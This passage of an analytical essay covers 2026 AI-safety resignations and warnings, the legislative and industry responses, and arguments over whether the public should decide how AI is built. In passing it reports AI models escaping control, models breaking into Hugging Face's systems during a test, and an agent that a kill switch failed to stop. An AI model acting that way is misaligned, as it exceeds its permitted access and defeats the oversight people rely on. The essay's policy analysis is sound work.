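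A view means that the post appeared on a screen, so the 169 million views came from fewer than 169 million people. Many of those people read only the first post. On 10 September, when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the post with the claim about private fears, that post had 24.1 million views and the first had well over 100 million.

paddo credits the colleagues, arguing that they turned one person's claim into a disclosure. The timing makes this hard to assess. L.A. Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) has Hubinger replying within minutes, while The Next Web dates the reply to the following day. The post had passed 100 million views overnight, so on the second account a large part of the spread may have come before the most important endorsement. Support from inside a company can't be enough by itself either, because Altman had publicly told Leike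 that he was right.

Coxon told *Wired* that the reaction to his warning was "a question of timing" after the summer's escapes, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. This is probably the best single explanation, since the escapes made the danger easier to believe in. But the July letter came out much sooner after the break-in, with far more senior names, and caused less of a stir. It was a careful request to a government, written with a company's help, while Coxon had given up his job and wrote as if he were talking to the reader.

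Lichtenberg also points to the backlash against data centres. Polls showed opinion turning in February and March 2026, and by September 64 per cent in one survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. In the same survey, 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices. People who resent an industry for their power bills may be more willing to believe its critics, but worry about bills has nothing to do with extinction. Many people who saw the post must also have lived outside the United States.

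Some AI boosters saw Coxon's thread as a coordinated plot. He did prepare for it. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, and he had taken advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly shared the thread. He says he had already decided to leave by then. Preparation may have helped the thread spread quickly at first, but the Right to Warn signatories had a Harvard law professor and three famous endorsers and drew no comparable response.

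Three posts can't separate these explanations, because Coxon had every advantage at once. A small advantage can also produce a huge difference in reach. Suppose that two posts each start with 100,000 views, and that in each round of sharing every view leads to an average of 1.3 new views for one post and 1.7 for the other. After 12 rounds the first has about 10 million views and the second about 141 million. The second post's rate of sharing was only about 30 per cent higher, yet it got 14 times as many views. A friendly algorithm or a few well-followed accounts early on could cause such a difference, so luck may have mattered a good deal. Lichtenberg uses research on availability cascades to make a similar point.

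### What followed, and what the warning caused

| Date in September 2026 | Event | Connection with Coxon's warning |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Senator Ted Cruz calls the risk "scary as hell"; British politicians call for a treaty or a ban | Direct response |
| 12 | Amodei publishes his call for a slowdown, and rival chief executives back it | Possible, but he gives other reasons |
| 14 | President Trump calls the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax | Mainly an answer to the companies' leaders |
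| 15 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal ask for a vote on their AI testing bill | Their letter cites the hacking incidents |

Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's thread. He wrote that he had become convinced AI companies must slow down because models had begun to speed up the building of their successors and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of models might do. He might well have published something similar without the thread, since he had signed the July letter and a three-step plan for the industry is hard to write in four days. Coxon probably affected when the essay appeared and how many people paid attention. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the thread had prepared the audience for the essay.

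Coxon and Amodei agreed much more on the danger than on the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that included authoritarian governments. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and also promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

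The later steps required governments to act, and the two most important governments refused. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, and China dismissed the executives' concerns as fearmongering. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips used to train these models, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. He called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" and said that if the experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. The White House then called in the heads of the biggest companies, and six of the companies, including Nvidia, promised in writing to police themselves.

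Congress was interested but passed nothing. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes members of both parties promoting bills after the warnings, including one requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. The main proposals predated Coxon's thread, and Bernie Sanders had already been working on a bill to pause development. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves and that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. The House then prepared to leave for six weeks. None of the bills was voted down, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that none had enough support to pass.

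If Coxon had resigned quietly, there would almost certainly have been no public replies from Hubinger and Marks, no remark from Cruz, and no answer from Amodei on CNN. The bills and the calls for pacing would still have existed but would have received less attention. The most concrete change was Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, though its connection with Coxon is uncertain. That commitment was worth more than Amodei's agreement with Coxon because outsiders can see whether the company keeps it. In November, Amodei went on to propose legislation, and OpenAI's leaders suggested limits of their own.

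### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. He had helped write the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its leading models, according to The Indian Express.

Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. Robinson argued that this practice makes failures certain, and that losing control of an AI system would do far more harm than a nuclear meltdown. Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where several safeguards have to fail before anyone gets hurt. The essay cited the Hugging Face break-in and a later incident in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent.

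An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". This only partly answers the criticism, because a company can pause whenever it notices a problem and still have too few safeguards against problems it hasn't noticed. Robinson's argument rests on incidents and a method that outsiders can examine, so it is easier to assess than a probability of extinction. Comparing a published safety report with the tests behind it would have been even more persuasive, but would probably have required revealing confidential material. No change at OpenAI has been publicly traced to the essay.

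Robinson also thought it would have been right to stay and fight for a different culture, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. Leaving also had a downside for safety, because someone else, probably with less experience, now had to oversee the reports.

### Why whistleblower law hardly mattered

Whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who face retaliation for giving information to officials or managers. Leike, Sharma, Coxon and Robinson gave opinions to the public and left by their own choice, so even a strong federal law would have done little for them. Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares by resigning, and no statute treats that as retaliation.

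Leike criticised OpenAI in the same week that Vox revealed its exit terms, before the company abandoned them. By the time Coxon left OpenAI and then Anthropic, both companies had stopped using those clauses as a standard term. Coxon was free to accuse both former employers in one post more because Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and the press had covered his refusal, than because of any legislation.

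Hubinger and Marks took a greater legal risk than Coxon did, because they were still at-will employees and no American whistleblower statute clearly covers a post on X about what a company's staff believe. They relied on Anthropic's tolerance, which was easier to count on because its chief executive held much the same view. AI companies have tolerated very grim opinions from their staff, but OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff a few weeks later, over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, suggests that they will fire people over suspected leaks of technical secrets.

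Securities law could still protect employees who disclose some of these judgements. Before their planned stock market listings, OpenAI and Anthropic must each describe their risks in a prospectus for investors. If a prospectus claimed that the company had a reliable plan for controlling superintelligent systems, and an employee knew that the head of alignment thought it had none, the employee could report a possible securities violation to the SEC with protection under the Dodd-Frank Act.

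## Who should decide how AI is built

Blake Lemoine told the *Washington Post* that people had a right to shape technology that might significantly affect their lives, an argument that didn't depend on whether Google's chatbot LaMDA had feelings. He expected the technology to benefit everyone, but he accepted that others might disagree and said that "maybe us at Google shouldn't be the ones making all the choices". Joelle Pineau, then a senior researcher at Meta, made a similar point to the newspaper about large corporations' control of language models.

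Lemoine's remark was casual, but it contains an argument with four premises:

1. AI affects nearly everyone.
2. A few companies decide how to build it.
3. People have a claim to a say in decisions that affect them.
4. They can't use that say without knowing what insiders know.

If all four are true, secrecy about AI deprives people of something the companies owe them, and an employee who informs the public helps restore it.

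### Who is affected and who decides

In 2022 the first premise was mostly a prediction, since LaMDA was still an internal system. It is now much easier to defend. During an OpenAI test, models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, and people who never use chatbots can lose their jobs to them. But the effects are very uneven, which matters for how much say each person should have.

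The second premise needs more qualification. Alberto argues that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. They choose what to train, how long to test it and when to release it, within the limits of laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. But no company chooses the speed of the whole industry, which results from several firms each trying not to fall behind. In OpenAI's November 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman complain that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. If nobody controls the pace, the case for a public decision is stronger, because even a well-meaning company can't fix the problem alone.

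### The all-affected principle

Political theorists call the third premise the all-affected principle. If a town votes to dump its waste in a river, the people downstream have a grievance even if the vote was fair. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Robert Dahl called the principle the best general rule for deciding who should be included in a decision, though he found it less convincing than it first looks.

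One difficulty with giving a say to everyone a decision affects is that nobody knows who they are until the decision is made. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), concluded that the principle should therefore include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give almost everyone in the world a say in almost everything. This is absurd for a local bus timetable, but it is close to what the principle ought to imply for a system that its own builders think could escape human control. However, no institution exists through which the whole world could vote.

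Another difficulty is that being affected by a decision sometimes gives a person no claim to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gives the example of a woman who receives several marriage proposals. Her choice deeply affects every suitor, but none of them gets a vote. A company could likewise tell Lemoine that it may choose its own products and that disappointed people may buy others. That reply works for a chatbot's tone or price but not for a danger to people's lives, because people have a right not to be endangered without good reason, while the suitors had no right to the marriage.

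The principle also doesn't specify how much say each person should get. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey have proposed sharing power in proportion to people's stakes, which seems fair but requires someone to measure them. It also isn't obvious who should get a say. Future generations have a stake in AI but can't vote, and if Lemoine had been right that LaMDA was sentient, the chatbot would have had a claim too.

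The third premise is therefore defensible in a narrower form, which is that people have a claim to a say over serious risks that others impose on them. They can exercise that claim by electing legislators who regulate those risks, without voting on every product launch.

### The gap between insiders and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, provides the most direct evidence on the fourth premise. In the survey, 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff said AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with only 5 per cent of US workers.

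The gap could mean that insiders know something the rest of the country doesn't. It could also mean that people who expect great things of AI apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that working there and holding shares in the company encourage that expectation. The survey can't separate these explanations. Its figures also cover only what people expect AI to be able to do, not how dangerous they expect it to be.

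The public's view is moving towards the insiders'. Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults for the study in August 2026, and in a September survey of 7,613 the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery from AI was five points higher, at 44 per cent, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Chance alone would rarely produce such a rise in samples this large. Jacob Coxon's warning and the responses to it came between the two surveys, but so did much other AI news.

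The fourth premise is too strong. People can decide without inside knowledge that someone independent should test new models, just as passengers who know nothing about wings can support aircraft inspections. But they do need inside knowledge to judge whether a particular model is safe enough, or whether a company's testing is any good. What people can see also influences what they vote on. In November 2026, Americans passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, which are large buildings that neighbours can see. The public can't see failed safety tests in the same way.

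### Objections

Under this argument, the public would decide how much risk is acceptable and who should check it. Some people object that the public doesn't know enough, but technical skill doesn't settle either question. Experts also share many of the public's worries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of AI experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. Yet both groups thought current laws were too weak and lacked confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, according to WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts*.

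A better objection is that opinions about AI are unstable and that answers depend on the question. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites a finding that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. But when Anthropic (2026) asked people to choose the three things that would best ensure AI served humanity, only 27 per cent included slowing it down for safety. The two results are compatible, but a politician could quote either. A company or government that followed each poll would be following whoever wrote the questions. This is a good reason to give people time and information before asking them, and to turn settled majorities into law, which doesn't change with next month's poll. Some majorities do look settled. In Anthropic's survey, 71 per cent supported government involvement in AI, with a majority in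 every state.

Democratic procedure is also slow, though partly by choice. Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that legislation "moves very slowly" while AI advances rapidly, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves because AI was likely to outrun other action, though it added that this should not replace government action. But California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws in little more than a year, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report, treats the states as places to test different approaches. Even a law that takes a long time to pass can let an agency make quick decisions afterward. Companies that propose slowing themselves down also can't credibly treat the speed of AI as fixed.

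Rivals abroad may not join a slowdown in AI development. President Trump rejected one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, who nevertheless thinks China is too far behind to threaten the American lead. In response to the competition, Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with export controls on chips and better protection of model weights. Competition with China is a reason for a country to accept more risk, but it doesn't settle who should weigh that reason. The public could hear the case and choose to race. Trump, who was elected, has more or less made that choice, and people who want the public to decide have to accept that it may decide against them.

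The last objection is that customers and shareholders already discipline companies. Amodei makes a version of this argument about job applicants in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. This probably works for practices that applicants can see and value. But market pressure can't protect people who aren't customers, applicants or owners, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however much harm the company does.

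Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the release would leave society worse off on average. But the shareholders' expected loss is only $10 billion (1 per cent of $1 trillion). They would be $40 billion better off on average, so they would approve the release even if they understood the risk perfectly.

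### Legislation and the 2026 elections

Legislation gives the public the firmest say because companies have to obey it. But voters choose a candidate on many issues at once, and observers disagree about how much AI mattered when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Wiblin ranks AI fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the result partly to anxiety about AI and technology. The data-centre measures are clearer evidence of what voters want, but Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of those that passed were in Ohio and that some only added approval or zoning rules.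 The measures show local opposition to buildings, but not what voters think about testing models.

The companies and their backers also took part in the election. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns, and a group linked to Anthropic supported candidates who wanted stricter rules, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Much of the pro-industry money backed losing candidates, so it didn't buy the result, but few citizens who want a say in how OpenAI works could spend as much as the Brockmans did.

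The next Congress may not be able to turn public opinion into law. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to Wiblin. Passing a bill over a filibuster takes 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat agreed, 11 Republican senators and dozens of Republican representatives would have to join them. Congress can still hold hearings and demand documents without passing a law. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026).

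### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence, debate a question and make recommendations. An assembly addresses worries about expertise and unstable opinion better than an election or a poll does. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the abortion law, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly unfiltered, but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly's influence depends almost entirely on what the government has committed to do with its advice.

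In 2024, Belgium's government convened 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI, but their recommendations had no legal force. An assembly judging the safety of frontier models would also need test results that companies keep secret. Legislators could give the assembly's expert advisers access to those results under a duty of confidentiality, as courts do with trade secrets.

### Consultations run by companies

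In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. It said from the start that the experiments would not bind the company. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners tried methods such as holding small video discussions among strangers and asking participants which values should guide a chatbot's advice on abortion. OpenAI reported in January 2024 that participants' views often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, and that teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access. It set up a small team to develop ways of collecting public input.

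In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. The researchers asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 Americans what the principles should be. Participants wrote short statements on an online platform and voted on one another's, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own list.

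The two lists overlapped by about half. The public's list gave more weight to impartiality and to making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. But the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. This is good evidence that public input needn't make a model worse, but weaker evidence of public control, because the researchers chose the question, removed unsuitable statements and decided how to turn the rest into principles.

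When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle on respect for disability rights that it said came from this research. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had compared the views of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, so the changes probably reached users.

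Later consultations have been much larger, with less visible effect. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages in December 2025. Participants were Claude users who chose to answer, so the study left out people who avoid AI. Anthropic states on its *Societal Impacts* page that findings like these lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, but it names no specific change. Anthropic also surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest figure for any institution, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government and 43 per cent for independent experts. There is little reason to suspect that Anthropic arranged this result, since it is unflattering to the company.

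Those figures don't clearly support any answer to Lemoine's question. Most Americans want the government involved, but few trust it to decide. Giving legal powers to independent experts would probably be the most popular arrangement, though fewer than half of Americans trusted them either.

No company used these consultations to ask the public whether it should build a more powerful model at all, with a promise to follow the answer. Participants have influenced how a chatbot talks about disability, which has some value, but Coxon and most of the others who spoke out were worried about larger decisions.

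### The companies' proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both published proposals that would restrict their own companies. Amodei wants legislation with five parts: a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train or internally use a new frontier model, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, limits on using AI to improve AI, and control over the pace of the whole industry (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Under the limits on using AI to improve AI, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and an agency could extend the wait (Ekonomist, *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, in Turkish).

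Altman and Brockman propose that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that passing each limit require proof of adequate safeguards. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

The table compares these with two other plans, the White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules exist.

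| Plan | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can stop a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies, meeting regularly | An outside auditor, with no common government appointee | The company itself |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | AI developers together | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei's legislation | Congress | Government agencies or testers they license, and embedded evaluators | The government |
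| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress | Not specified in news reports | The law itself, through the ban |

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common method of testing. It therefore leaves nearly all decisions to the people at AI companies, who Lemoine thought shouldn't be making all the choices.

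OpenAI's proposal is unclear about who should decide. The post calls how far AI should exceed human intelligence a question "that society must answer", and Altman wrote on X that society would soon have to decide, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. But the post has developers set common standards and describes no way for society to answer. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested the idea a week earlier without specifying the first safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Still, OpenAI has published its perplexity scores over time, which gives outsiders a little more to judge it by.

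Of the two plans, Amodei's would give elected legislators more control. The government could block both public releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. States could mostly go further than the federal rules, and companies would remain liable for harm. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defected could endanger everyone. Anthropic's own rules illustrate the limits of self-regulation, since the company has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve future ones, less than a quarter of the shortest wait he suggests for all companies.

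Critics doubt that Anthropic will support the proposals its chief executive describes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of them but says the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only in the face of imminent catastrophe. As a test, he proposes writing a strong bill and publicly asking Anthropic whether it supports it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also quotes two researchers at the AI Futures Project, who fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval" because regulators can't yet reliably measure how dangerous a model will be.

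Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks who would audit the risk assessments. He notes that Anthropic writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its own policy, and he thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised. If he is right, a legislature could have final legal authority and still depend on documents the companies wrote for it, though insiders could explain how the two frameworks differ.

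### Whether the argument justifies disclosing secrets

The argument strongly supports employees who speak openly about risk. If people are entitled to a say over serious dangers, they need to hear from those who understand the dangers best, and an employee who shares an opinion still leaves the decision to the listeners. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent systems was useful in this way, because it could inform a voter or senator without revealing anything about how Anthropic trains its models.

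The argument that the public should decide how AI is built supports disclosing failed tests and false assurances, but not training methods, which voters don't need in order to regulate AI. An employee who publishes a dangerous method on those grounds makes an irreversible decision for everyone without asking them, the same fault Lemoine saw in Google.

Disclosure is most justified when a company misleads the people who are deciding on the public's behalf. Suppose the tester in the earlier example, whose company hid a model's failed test, learns that the company has also told a Senate committee the model passed. Because of this, the committee is about to drop a testing requirement. The tester should give the committee the real figures, in confidence if possible, because otherwise the senators would be voting on false information. If the committee ignored the evidence and voted anyway, there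 would be a good case for telling a newspaper, since voters could then hold the senators responsible. The case would be much weaker if the committee had seen the figures, debated them openly and decided to accept the risk. The tester could still call that a terrible decision without releasing anything more.
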